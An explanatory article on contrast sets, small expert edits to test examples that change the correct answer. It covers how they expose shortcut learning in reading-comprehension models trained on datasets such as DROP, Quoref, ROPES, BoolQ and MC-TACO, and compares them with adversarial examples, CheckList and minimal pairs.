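# Contrast sets as a test of reading-comprehension models' decision boundaries

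## Why a held-out test can miss what a model has learned

A contrast set consists of a test example and a few slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets as a supplement to the usual way of testing language-processing models in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They did so because a model could score well on the usual test by following accidental patterns in a dataset, without having the skill the dataset's makers meant to test. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, five of which test reading comprehension.

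### The task and its scores

A reading-comprehension model receives a passage and a question about it, and has to return the answer. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions on Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions and marked the answers in the text. In one example, the passage describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to find the right sentence and see that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place.

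From about 2018, developers usually built models for this task by fine-tuning a language model such as Google's BERT, which had already learned general patterns of English by predicting hidden words in books and Wikipedia. They showed it passages and questions from the dataset and gradually adjusted its internal weights to make the gold label (the answer that the dataset counts as correct) more probable. The amount of extra training could be small. In *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) went through 9,400 training questions five times in batches of 24, or about 2,000 adjustments. Without fine-tuning, their pretrained models did no better than always giving the most common answer. During fine-tuning, the model picks up whatever regularities link questions to answers in the training examples.

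Researchers set some examples aside before training so they can test whether the model has learned more than the training examples themselves. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their articles to training, 10% to development (checks made while building a model) and 10% to the final test. This is called a held-out test. It is also called an i.i.d. test, short for "independent and identically distributed", because the training and test examples are random draws from one collection.

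Where the possible answers form a fixed list, such as "yes" and "no", the score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Free-text answers need something more forgiving. Exact match gives a point only if the model's answer is identical to the gold answer, apart from trifles such as articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the model's words that occur in the gold answer, and R the share of the gold answer's words that the model produced, then

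F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For the gold answer "Annual Financial Report", the reply "Financial Report" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so it gets an F1 of 0.8 and an exact match of 0. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

### Five datasets

Five reading-comprehension datasets from 2019 recur in the work on contrast sets.

- Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, collected 96,567 questions that require adding, counting, sorting or comparing things mentioned in a paragraph. One passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question is how many more dollars it fetched.
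- Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Quoref*, aimed at coreference, the ability to tell which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. When a passage reads "Declan fights them", the model has to work out that "them" means the three van thieves of the sentence before.
- ROPES, which Lin, Tafjord and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations*, introduced, tests whether a model can apply a cause and effect from one text to a new situation. A background passage explains that animal pollinators make fertilisation more efficient, a second text describes two categories of flower, and the question is which category has the more efficient fertilisation.
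- BoolQ consists of 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google's search engine, each with a Wikipedia paragraph, and Clark and colleagues meant it to test inference from what a text implies. A paragraph on the San Jose Sharks reports that they reached the Stanley Cup finals once and lost, from which it follows that they have never won.
- MC-TACO, by Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*, covers common sense about time: how long events last, how often and when they happen, in what order, and whether a state persists. The model judges each of several candidate answers as likely or unlikely, for instance that a company chairman spoke for 30 minutes, or for nine hours.

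MC-TACO uses "exact match" in its own sense, counting a question as correct only if the model judges every candidate answer correctly. On this strict measure, the best BERT system of Zhou and colleagues scored 42.7, compared with an F1 of 69.9. MC-TACO also has no ordinary training set, because its creators thought a system should already have knowledge of the world. They released 30% of the data to define the task and kept 70% for the test.

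### How artifacts arise, and why a random split keeps them

An annotation artifact is a pattern, introduced when a dataset is made, that lets a model predict the answer without the intended skill. The best-documented case comes from a related task, natural language inference. A model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, a large dataset from 2015, crowdworkers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

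Workers who write thousands of sentences find quick ways of doing it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) identifies several. Workers replaced "dog" with "animal" or dropped a number to write a true sentence, added a purpose to write one that might be true, and used a negation to write a false one. They also made sentences false by saying the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity, or by mentioning a cat, since many captions described dogs. As a result, "sleeping" and "cat" hardly ever occur in entailment examples, although neither word has anything to do with entailment itself. The instructions may have contributed, since their sample hypotheses included "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became associated with entailment. Each of the five words most closely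 tied to contradiction appears in at most 3.2% of contradictions. Together, though, such cues were enough for a simple word-counting classifier that never saw the premise to label 67% of the test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

DROP has similar patterns. Gardner and colleagues, several of whom had helped to make the dataset, report that "2" is the most frequent answer to questions beginning "How many", and that questions about the order of events typically follow the order of the passage. In one passage, King Charles sailed to Castile in 1517 and travelled to Barcelona in 1518, and the question is which place he went to first. A model that compares the dates will answer "Castile", and so will a model that picks whichever place comes first in the text. This ordering pattern probably comes partly from the choice of passages, as well as from crowdworkers'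 habits. Dua and colleagues had looked for passages with a narrative sequence of events, and narratives mostly present events in the order in which they happened.

A random split puts the same patterns in the test set as in the training set. If a shortcut yields the gold answer on a share *a* of the whole collection, its expected score on *n* randomly drawn test questions is also *a*, with a standard deviation of about √(a(1 − a)/n). For the 9,622 test questions in DROP, that is at most half a percentage point, or somewhat more in practice because Dua and colleagues kept all questions on one passage together. A shortcut that worked in training therefore works about as well on the test. For example, "sleeping" is as rare among the entailments in SNLI's test set as in its training set, and the test contains almost no examples on which a model that relied on the word would go wrong.

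Models can also learn patterns in how individual workers write. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied OpenBookQA, a set of science questions in which one worker had written 24% of the examples. A BERT model trained to identify the author of a question recognised that worker with an F1 of 0.8. They also tested models on five groups of five workers, each time excluding the group's questions from training. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. The effect was smaller in MultiNLI, an inference dataset with over 400,000 examples by 380 workers, where the largest drop was about five points and two of the five groups scored slightly higher than the random split.

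When Lin and colleagues first split the ROPES questions by situation, models scored well because the same prolific workers had written questions on both sides of the split. They therefore gave the training, development and test sets different authors, so the ROPES test is not a held-out test in the strict sense. Changing the authors also changed the mix of answers. *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* (2020) reports that noun phrases make up less than half of the test answers, a very different mix from the training and development sets, and recommends treating the development set as the in-domain test.

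### Leaving out part of the input

One way to look for artifacts is to train a new model on examples with part of the input removed and see how well it does, which is called a partial-input baseline. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did this for several reading-comprehension datasets by replacing either the questions or the passages with random ones. The first five rows below are their results, and the other three come from the datasets' creators.

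| Dataset and score (%) | Whole input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs (accuracy) | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, names (accuracy) | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What (accuracy) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN (accuracy) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (exact match) | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 28.4 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Quoref (F1) | 66.4 | – | 29.3 |
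| BoolQ (accuracy) | 76.9 | 64.5 | 66.7 |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing and ten words to choose from. For missing verbs, a model did slightly better without the story than with it. In Who-did-What, where the answer is a person's name, a model that was not shown the question still picked the right name more than half the time, from an average of 3.5 candidates. SQuAD was much harder to answer from partial input, though its near-zero score with the question alone is partly due to the format, since the answer has to be a stretch of the passage. BoolQ's two partial-input scores are less impressive than they look, because always answering "yes" scores 62.2%.

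Low accuracy from a model that sees only part of each example is weaker evidence than it seems that a dataset has no shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, planted a code word in each SNLI premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the two words together revealed the label. A model needed both sentences to use the code, and with both it could read off every answer. Even without planted words, adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although a reader should not be able to judge from that noun alone whether the hypothesis follows.

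Models given only the question or only the passage scored low on DROP, and Dua and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign that the dataset's biases were small. But neither model could have found the event-order shortcut, because the question names the two events and the passage puts them in order. The question-only model also could not exploit the popularity of "2" as an answer, because it could answer only with words copied from the question.

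A high score from a model given only part of the input proves that a cue exists, but a model that sees the whole input may not depend on it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) still has to draw this distinction for current evaluations. Showing that the full model relies on the cue requires evidence about that model. Dasigi and colleagues found that the answer was the first or most frequent entity in the paragraph for 51% of the Quoref questions BERT answered correctly, compared with 12% of those it got wrong. This is consistent with a model that favours prominent names, though questions about a main character may also be easier for a model that does track who is who. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) provides firmer evidence by showing that leading Quoref models scored considerably lower on a new sample of questions with fewer such biases.

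### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Collecting more examples in the same way won't fix the flaw, because it comes from the collection procedure and not from chance. If similar workers follow the same instructions on similar passages, the new examples will contain the same patterns in about the same proportions. A larger test set will then measure the inflated score more precisely, and a larger training set will give the model more examples of the shortcut to learn from.

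Removing examples that contain a shortcut can create new ones. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mainly in entailment and neutral examples, where it becomes a cue that the label is not contradiction. Another approach is to run a model while crowdworkers write questions, and to accept only those it gets wrong. DROP and Quoref were both collected this way, and both kept the patterns described above. Such a filter catches only the shortcuts that its own model uses. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset that BERT solved easily even though its wrong answers had been selected to fool a group of weaker classifiers.

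Gardner and colleagues concluded that nobody is likely to collect a dataset without such gaps, because language varies in too many ways at once. They left the datasets as they were and focused on individual test examples. After a model answers a question correctly, someone who knows the task well changes a few words so that a different answer becomes right, then checks whether the model's answer changes to match.

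## What a decision boundary is when the input is text

A classifier assigns each input a label, and its decision boundary is where the assigned label changes. Gardner and colleagues explain contrast sets with a toy example in two dimensions. Each input is a point with one of two labels, and the true boundary between the labels is a winding curve. The people who collect the data unintentionally leave some regions empty, and in the regions they cover, a straight line separates the labels well. A model trained on these points can learn that line, and a held-out test drawn from the same regions won't expose the mistake.

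Nobody can fill all the empty regions, so Gardner and colleagues take one test point, the pivot, and add new points in a small ball around it. If the true border runs through the ball and the model's straight line does not, some of the new points have a different label from the pivot, but the model gives them all the same label. These errors show that the model's border is in the wrong place near this pivot. Repeating this around many pivots produces a test set.

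The event-order pattern in DROP fits this picture. The rule "choose the place that comes first in the text" is the straight line, and the empty region consists of passages that mention the later event first. In the passage about King Charles, an editor could swap the dates, so that he sailed to Castile in 1518 and travelled to Barcelona in 1517. The correct answer would then be Barcelona, but a model that goes by the order of mention would still answer Castile. The ball has to be small so that an edit changes the correct answer but keeps the misleading cues of the original.

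### The definitions

A decision boundary usually means the surfaces that separate the labels, such as a curve on a sheet of paper. Gardner and colleagues instead define it as the partition, the set of all inputs with their correct labels, {(x, y)}. They treat the two definitions as equivalent in a continuous space, but the partition is easier to work with for text. No series of ever-smaller steps connects "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" to "Did Deion Sanders ever play in a world series?", so there is no obvious place to draw a curve. One can still list both questions with their correct labels, "no" for the first and "yes" for the second.

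The local decision boundary around a pivot x is then the set

{(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε},

where d is a distance between inputs, ε is a small limit, and y′ is the correct label of x′. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set. Editors typically choose examples with y′ ≠ y, but the definition does not require it. One of the ten datasets, MATRES, asks which of two events in a news text came first. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, one edit merely moves the clause "once she was picked" to the front, and the order of events stays the same.

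The boundary described so far is the true one. A model also partitions the inputs by the answers it would give, and contrast consistency measures whether the two partitions agree on every example in a contrast set.

The formulas don't define d or specify how to draw the sample. Gardner and colleagues left both to the judgment of experts, who write a version similar to the original but different in a way that matters. Nobody gives ε a value. In practice, an example is near the pivot if someone who knows the task thinks it is. The size of the edits varies a good deal. In a test of sentence parsing, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency", a change to one noun phrase. The editors changed half a dozen phrases to turn a favourable film review into a hostile one. The balls around the pivots therefore differ in size between datasets, which is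 one reason not to compare the scores directly.

### How contrast sets differ from other tests

An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model's answer changes but the gold label does not. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) made such examples by adding a sentence to SQuAD paragraphs. One paragraph reports that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. They added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The correct answer is still Elway, but a model that had previously answered correctly now answered Jeff Dean. Across sixteen models, the average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. People who write contrast sets change the gold label and do not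 consult a model while writing.

The difference between adversarial examples and contrast sets is less clear-cut in reading comprehension than in image classification. Adversarial examples for image classifiers exploit oversensitivity, since noise too faint for a person to see changes the model's answer. Jia and Liang say the sentences they add to passages exploit the opposite weakness, which they call overstability: the model doesn't respond when a small difference in wording changes the meaning. Contrast sets look for the same weakness. The attack also worked without consulting the model. In their main procedure, Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences on each model and kept the most damaging one. But when they added a single sentence at random, the scores of the four models they studied most closely still fell from between 71% and 80% to between 39% and 47%.

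Label-preserving tests also keep the answer fixed, but they are not designed to fool a particular model. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both original and reworded versions of three benchmarks. A compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 23, reworded the text by either substituting synonyms or restructuring sentences, for instance from active to passive. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, the average F1 fell by 3.4 points with synonyms and by 2.7 with restructured sentences. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by 7.7 and 1.6 points respectively. Larger models tended to lose less than smaller ones on SQuAD but more on MMLU, where some of the smallest already scored close to chance and could not fall much further.

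Some of the drop in accuracy on MMLU may be due to poor synonyms. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". Even a psychology student might hesitate over the reworded options. Somebody therefore has to check that edits meant to preserve the label do so, just as they have to check the new labels in a contrast set.

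A model can pass a label-preserving test by ignoring the words that changed. A model that answered "yes" to every question in BoolQ would give the same answers after any rewording, but it would get at least one question wrong in any contrast set containing both a "yes" and a "no". *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020) reports that label-changing edits lowered accuracy more than label-preserving ones for RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, trained on the inference dataset MultiNLI.

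*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method adapted from software testing. CheckList starts from a list of abilities, such as handling negation, and uses up to three types of test for each.

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple new examples, often made from a template. Told that "Jeremy is more optimistic than Taylor" and asked "Who is more pessimistic?", a BERT model answered "Jeremy". It got every question of this type wrong, despite an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD.
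- An invariance test is a label-preserving test, for example with a typo in the question.
- A directional expectation test changes the input so that the output should change in a known way. If a model judges whether two questions are duplicates, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in only one of them should make it answer that they are not.

The directional test comes closest to a contrast set. But testers usually apply one rule, such as swapping place names, to many examples, and they do not need to know the original labels. Someone writing a contrast set works on one pivot at a time and can change whatever its answer depends on.

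Linguists have long worked with minimal pairs, originally two words that differ in a single sound and in meaning, such as "pat" and "bat". *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests grammar with 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A language model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. This measures a preference between two sentences, whereas in a contrast set the model has to answer each example separately.

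A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Hector Levesque proposed a challenge based on such pairs in 2011 and that several systems scored above 90% by 2019. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge the schemas as a forerunner of their work. Schema writers compose both sentences from scratch to test common sense, whereas Gardner and colleagues start from examples in an existing test set, so their results are evidence about that dataset and the models trained on it.

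### Whether there is a true boundary

Under the definition, every input has one correct label, but people do not always agree on what it is. According to *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski inspected examples from five language-inference datasets in 2019 and found a substantial second opinion among the annotators on about 20% of them. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) describes a case in which 82 of 100 annotators took technological advancement to entail advancement in electronics. The other 18 annotators' answer is defensible, since technology can advance in other fields.

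*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes two reasons annotators disagree. They may hold different, equally defensible views of the right label, or they may express their views unreliably. If unreliability is the only problem, a true boundary still exists and more careful annotation will reveal it, but if their views differ, each annotator has a separate partition and a model cannot match them all.

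Because a contrast set is only a sample, its author can avoid many disputed cases. In MC-TACO, most people will find it likely that a company chairman spoke for 30 minutes and unlikely that he spoke for nine hours. They would split on some length in between, but the author can pick examples well to either side without finding it. The test then leaves out the disputed cases. Picking examples this far apart also conflicts with the aim of keeping edits small, because the closer two examples with different labels are, the more likely people are to disagree about one of them.

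Gardner and colleagues checked four of their datasets by answering examples that other team members had edited. On ROPES, their answers exactly matched the gold answers for 76% of the original questions and 73% of the edited ones. The edits added little disagreement, but even these experts didn't match the gold answer about a quarter of the time, perhaps partly because they worded it differently. On Quoref, their F1 fell further, from 95.2 to 88.4.

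BoolQ poses a different problem because its questions, though they have definite answers, are whatever people typed into Google. Gardner and colleagues concede that the questions have no clear set of "intended phenomena" behind them, so an editor has little to go by in deciding which differences to test. According to one paragraph, for example, the White House has been the residence of every US president since John Adams in 1800. The original question is whether the president lives there, and the edited one is whether George Washington did. To answer "no", a reader has to know or infer that Washington came before Adams. The edit is fair if BoolQ tests inference, as its creators hoped, but questionable if it tests whether a model can find a stated fact.

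Free-text answers do not divide neatly into labels. In DROP or Quoref, almost any change to a question can lead to a new answer, so there are about as many labels as there are possible answers, and several wordings of one answer may be acceptable. When measuring consistency on these datasets and ROPES, Gardner and colleagues counted a reply as correct if its F1 was above 0.8. "Financial Report" just fails when the gold label is "Annual Financial Report". The rule can also be too lenient. If two gold answers are at least six words long and differ in only one word, the same reply can pass for both, although a true partition would give them separate labels.

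### How near an edited example is

Some edits change few words but make the task harder. In DROP, questions about American football often required several steps, such as finding two touchdowns and subtracting their lengths, while questions about wars and census results did not. Gardner and colleagues added steps to some of the war and census questions. In Quoref, they changed questions about a person's name into questions about the name of that person's father. A model could answer the original question for the right reasons but be unable to take the extra step. We would then learn little from its failure about the boundary around the original question.

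Gardner and colleagues themselves write that a contrast set should not introduce new challenges. In their defence, the added steps followed patterns already common in DROP's training questions and do not seem to have been the main difficulty. In a sample of 100 edited DROP questions, 38 had an added step. The tested model scored an F1 of 67.5 on these, compared with 53.2 where the edit reversed part of the question's meaning and 47.3 where it reordered events.

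The opposite can happen too, when an edit changes the meaning considerably but not the answer. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, studied whether language models' explanations fit the way the models behave. They edited multiple-choice questions, or the reasoning a model had given for its answer, and rated the strength of each edit by its effect on the argument for that answer:

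| Strength | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Does not interfere with the reasoning |
| 1 | May interfere, but does not remove the support for an answer |
| 2 | Weakens or removes the support for an answer, without clearly favouring another option |
| 3 | Clearly shifts the support to another option |

One question is what happens to bacon left too long on a hot stove. Changing "meat" to "vegetable" in the reasoning changes the meaning a lot but doesn't affect whether the bacon burns. In another question, a student has a litre of feathers and a litre of iron nails, and the edit increases the nails to two litres. The feathers are still lighter, so the edit's strength is 0, but one model switched to saying that they were heavier. A third question is what the mass of a mixture of 25 grams of salt and 1,000 grams of water is. When the water is changed to 500 grams, the correct answer is 525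 grams, which is not among the options, so in terms of the 2020 definition the edited question has no correct label. Le and colleagues rate this edit 2.

They also tested whether a computer could estimate strength from the difference between two texts. A common measure, cosine distance, compares the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents the texts. For edited questions, it had almost no correlation with a human annotator's ratings (−0.10), while a language model given the question, the reasoning and the rating guide reached 0.89. Cosine distance could still serve as d, which only has to measure how close two inputs are. But close inputs can have different answers, as contrast sets are meant to show, and the distance alone is not enough to identify which ones do.

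Four small language models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, often changed their answers after more than 20% of the strength-0 edits to questions. A contrast set can detect this fault only if it includes some edits that leave the answer unchanged. If every edit to a yes/no question changes the answer, a model that answers the pivot correctly and then switches after any edit would get every example right.

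## How experts write a contrast set

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who create a dataset also write its contrast sets, as the last stage of the work. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the phenomena the dataset should test. For DROP, these would include counting, comparing and putting events in order.
2. Pick pivots from the test set.
3. Edit the passage or the question so that the new answer depends on one of the listed phenomena.
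4. Write down the new gold label.
5. Ask a second person to check the edited example and its label.
6. Record the type of edit.

The pivots may not be typical of the test set, because many examples have no natural neighbour with a different answer. In sentence parsing, the edit had to make a prepositional phrase attach to a verb instead of a noun, or the reverse, and only a small fraction of sentences allowed this. These sentences were harder than average even before editing. The parser attached 64.7% of their phrases correctly, compared with about 79% for all prepositions in the data. A fair comparison therefore measures accuracy on the edited examples against accuracy on their own pivots.

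The amount of checking varied by dataset. For BoolQ, one person wrote all the edited questions and another verified them. For PERSPECTRUM, where the task is to tell whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, two people judged the label of each edited claim.

Recording the type of each edit lets researchers score a model separately on each type, instead of guessing afterwards why it failed. For MATRES, the editors noted whether they had changed the order in which a sentence mentions two events, the tense of a verb, or a conjunction such as "before". About a tenth of the edits involved some other change.

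### A worked example

Take an invented passage in the style of DROP:

> In 1881 the Penmarrow lifeboat rescued 14 people from the schooner *Alma*. In 1894 it rescued nine people from the steamer *Corvus*. It left service in 1922.

The question is "Which ship did the lifeboat reach first?", and the answer is the *Alma*. An editor makes three separate changes, each time starting from the original:

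| Edit | Correct answer | Shortcut, and the answer it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Swap 1881 and 1894 in the passage | *Corvus* | Take the ship mentioned first: *Alma* |
| Change "first" to "last" in the question | *Corvus* | Ignore the changed word: *Alma* |
| Change the question to "How many ships did the lifeboat reach before 1890?" | 1 | Give the most common answer to "How many": 2 |

Different edits expose flaws in different models. Suppose a model has learned to match "first" with the first ship mentioned in the text and "last" with the last one. It still answers correctly when an expert changes "first" to "last" in the question, and fails only when the expert swaps the ships' years in the text.

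A wrong answer doesn't always show which shortcut a model used. With the years swapped, a model that goes by order of mention and one that picks the ship with more people both answer *Alma*. To tell them apart, the editor can go back to the original passage and change "nine" to "nineteen". The correct answer is still *Alma*, and the first model still gives it, but the second switches to *Corvus*. Similarly, a model could answer "2" out of habit or because it counts every ship in the passage and ignores the date. Adding a third ship, rescued in 1901, would show which, since a model that counts every ship would then answer "3".

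Small wording changes can spoil an edit. With the years swapped, the second sentence reads more naturally as "In 1881 it had rescued nine people". But "had" also indicates that this rescue came earlier, so a model could get the order right without comparing the dates.

### Editing strategies for the five datasets

The following edits come from Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets. The gold answer is in brackets when the question has a fixed list of answers.

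| Dataset | Type of edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Inverted meaning | "shortest" | "longest" |
| DROP | Count changed to a list | "How many countries…" | "Which countries…" |
| Quoref | Question about a property | Asks which character has a secret identity | Asks for that character's nationality |
| ROPES | Reversed cause and effect | Gibberellins make a plant grow | Gibberellins make a plant stop growing |
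| ROPES | Changed situation | Grey tree frogs live in wooded areas | Grey tree frogs live in wetlands |
| BoolQ | Adjective | Is *The Fate of the Furious* the last movie? (no) | Is it the first of multiple movies? (yes) |
| BoolQ | Event | Did Deion Sanders ever win a World Series? (no) | Did he ever play in one? (yes) |
| BoolQ | Entity | Does the president live in the White House? (yes) | Did George Washington live there? (no) |
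| MC-TACO | Changed context | Tom is an alcoholic; he drinks every other night (likely) | Tom has very healthy habits; he drinks every other night (unlikely) |

The editors also added reasoning steps to some DROP questions. In the lifeboat passage, an equivalent edit would change "How many people did it rescue from the *Alma*?" (14) to "How many more people did it rescue from the *Alma* than from the *Corvus*?" (5).

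The experts reordered events in three ways, by changing the order in which the question names them, the order in which the passage mentions them, or their dates. If the question is which event came first, only new dates can change the answer, but the other changes can help show whether a model relies on order of mention. For example, if the passage about King Charles mentioned Barcelona before Castile but kept the years, the answer would still be Castile, while a model that relies on order of mention would switch to Barcelona.

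In Quoref, some edits made the passage harder to follow. The editors inserted sentences between a pronoun and the name it refers to, or replaced that name with one that occurs less often. The second change makes the question harder for a model that favours prominent names. Another edit changed a passage in which the secret agent Matt Helm has to stop the villain Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". The question is who has the gadgets. Changing the phrase to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets" moves the answer from Helm to Tung-Tze. But some readers would already have understood the original to mean that Tung-Tze has the gadgets, and for them the edit doesn't change the answer.

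In ROPES, an editor can change the background text, the situation or the question. One edit reversed a background text that said gibberellins make plants grow. The original statement is true, so a model has to follow the edited text instead of what it learned in training. Other edits made the situation more complicated. In one original situation, Sue puts two sugar cubes in her tea, and Ann puts the same amount of granulated sugar in hers. In the edited version, they swap their sugar first and then put it in iced tea. If the question is whose sugar dissolves faster, the swap changes the answer from Ann to Sue. The editors also adjusted questions that no longer fitted the changed text.

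The BoolQ editors kept each paragraph unchanged and wrote several new questions about it. One of their labels looks wrong. According to the paragraph on *The Fate of the Furious*, a ninth and a tenth film are due in 2020 and 2021, which implies that this is the eighth, yet the gold answer is "yes" when the question asks whether it is "the first of multiple movies". The label might be defensible if the question means the first of several films still to come, but few readers would read it that way. A second person had checked the BoolQ questions, so a second check does not catch every doubtful label.

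For MC-TACO, the editors changed the context but kept the question similar, so that it needed the same knowledge about time. They also rewrote candidate answers where necessary to keep a mixture of likely and unlikely ones. Otherwise a model could do well on an edited question by accepting or rejecting every answer.

### Size and labour

Gardner and colleagues report the number of examples and the approximate hours for each dataset. The last two columns follow from those figures.

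| Dataset | Edited examples | Contrast sets | Editors | Hours | Minutes per example | Minutes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 947 | 623 | 3 | 16 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Quoref | 700 | 415 | 4 | 35 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| ROPES | 974 | 974 | 2 | 65 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| BoolQ | 339 | 70 | 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 646 | 2 | 12 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Writing and checking 3,606 examples took 144 hours in total, or 2.4 minutes each. This figure assumes that the hours are totals for each team rather than each person, and it fits the average of one to three minutes per example that Gardner and colleagues give for most of their ten datasets. ROPES took somewhat longer, perhaps because an editor has to keep a background text, a situation and a question consistent with one another.

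Each parsing example took 10 to 15 minutes to write, four to six times the average for reading comprehension. One person wrote all 150. The writer had to find a sentence that allowed the edit, think of a new, natural-sounding noun phrase, and redo the grammatical annotation of that part of the sentence. In BoolQ, by comparison, the new label is a single word.

BoolQ took little effort per example but the most per contrast set of the five datasets, because each paragraph has almost five edited questions. The number of sets matters for precision, since questions about the same paragraph are not independent. If a model gets about half the sets entirely right, the standard deviation of that share is √(0.25/70), or 6 percentage points, for BoolQ's 70 sets and 1.6 points for the 974 sets of ROPES.

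Writing an edit is not much faster than writing a new question. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to write 36,000 SQuAD-style questions that a model would answer incorrectly, at a cost of about $27,000. The workers took 9 to 12 minutes on average to write up to five questions, so each question took at least about two minutes. Contrast sets are cheap mainly because a test needs only a few hundred examples, while a training set needs many thousands.

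### Dataset authors as editors

Gardner and colleagues prefer to have a dataset's authors, rather than crowdworkers, write its contrast set, because the authors know best which skills they wanted to test. An editor also has to judge whether a change stays within the range of the original data, which the researchers consider hard to explain to someone new to the task. For most of their ten contrast sets, the editors had helped create the original dataset.

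But people who overlooked a gap when they designed a dataset may overlook it again when they edit the test. Gardner and colleagues themselves don't expect even experts' intuition to reveal every gap. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) warn of "systematic omissions" in manual rewriting. An editor given "It is great for kids" may think of "not great" but miss "great for no one".

They had a language model generate the edits and asked crowdworkers only to reject unnatural sentences and label the rest, which took about 70% less human effort than writing edits by hand. The resulting contrast sets lowered models' accuracy by 9 to 19 points on three tasks, compared with an average of about 10 points for the experts' sets on classification tasks. This gives reason to doubt that only experts can write useful contrast sets. However, the three tasks were sentiment analysis, language inference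 and recognising duplicate questions, where the texts are mostly a sentence or two long. In reading comprehension, an edit also has to fit the rest of a passage. In addition, a similar fall in accuracy does not prove that two sets test the same skills.

### No model in the loop

Gardner and colleagues decided not to show editors a model's answers during editing, because seeing the answers would bias a contrast set towards that model's weaknesses.

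Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found such a bias when they filtered existing test sets. They used 18 models and four datasets, two for language inference and two for common sense. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its numerical representations of the texts and removed the test examples that most of these classifiers got right. All but the weakest models ranked several places lower on the examples filtered using their own representations than on the full test. The order of the other models also depended on which model was used for filtering. In the two inference datasets, stronger filters left more examples on which annotators had disagreed, so the comparison between models relied on the most doubtful labels.

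There is less evidence on writing new examples than on filtering existing ones. Phang and colleagues looked at ANLI, an inference dataset whose second and third rounds consist of examples that people wrote to fool RoBERTa. RoBERTa scored well below chance on these, while most other models scored near chance. The researchers found a similar but less clear pattern in the questions from *Beat the AI*, and drew no firm conclusion because these datasets involved only two of the models they tested.

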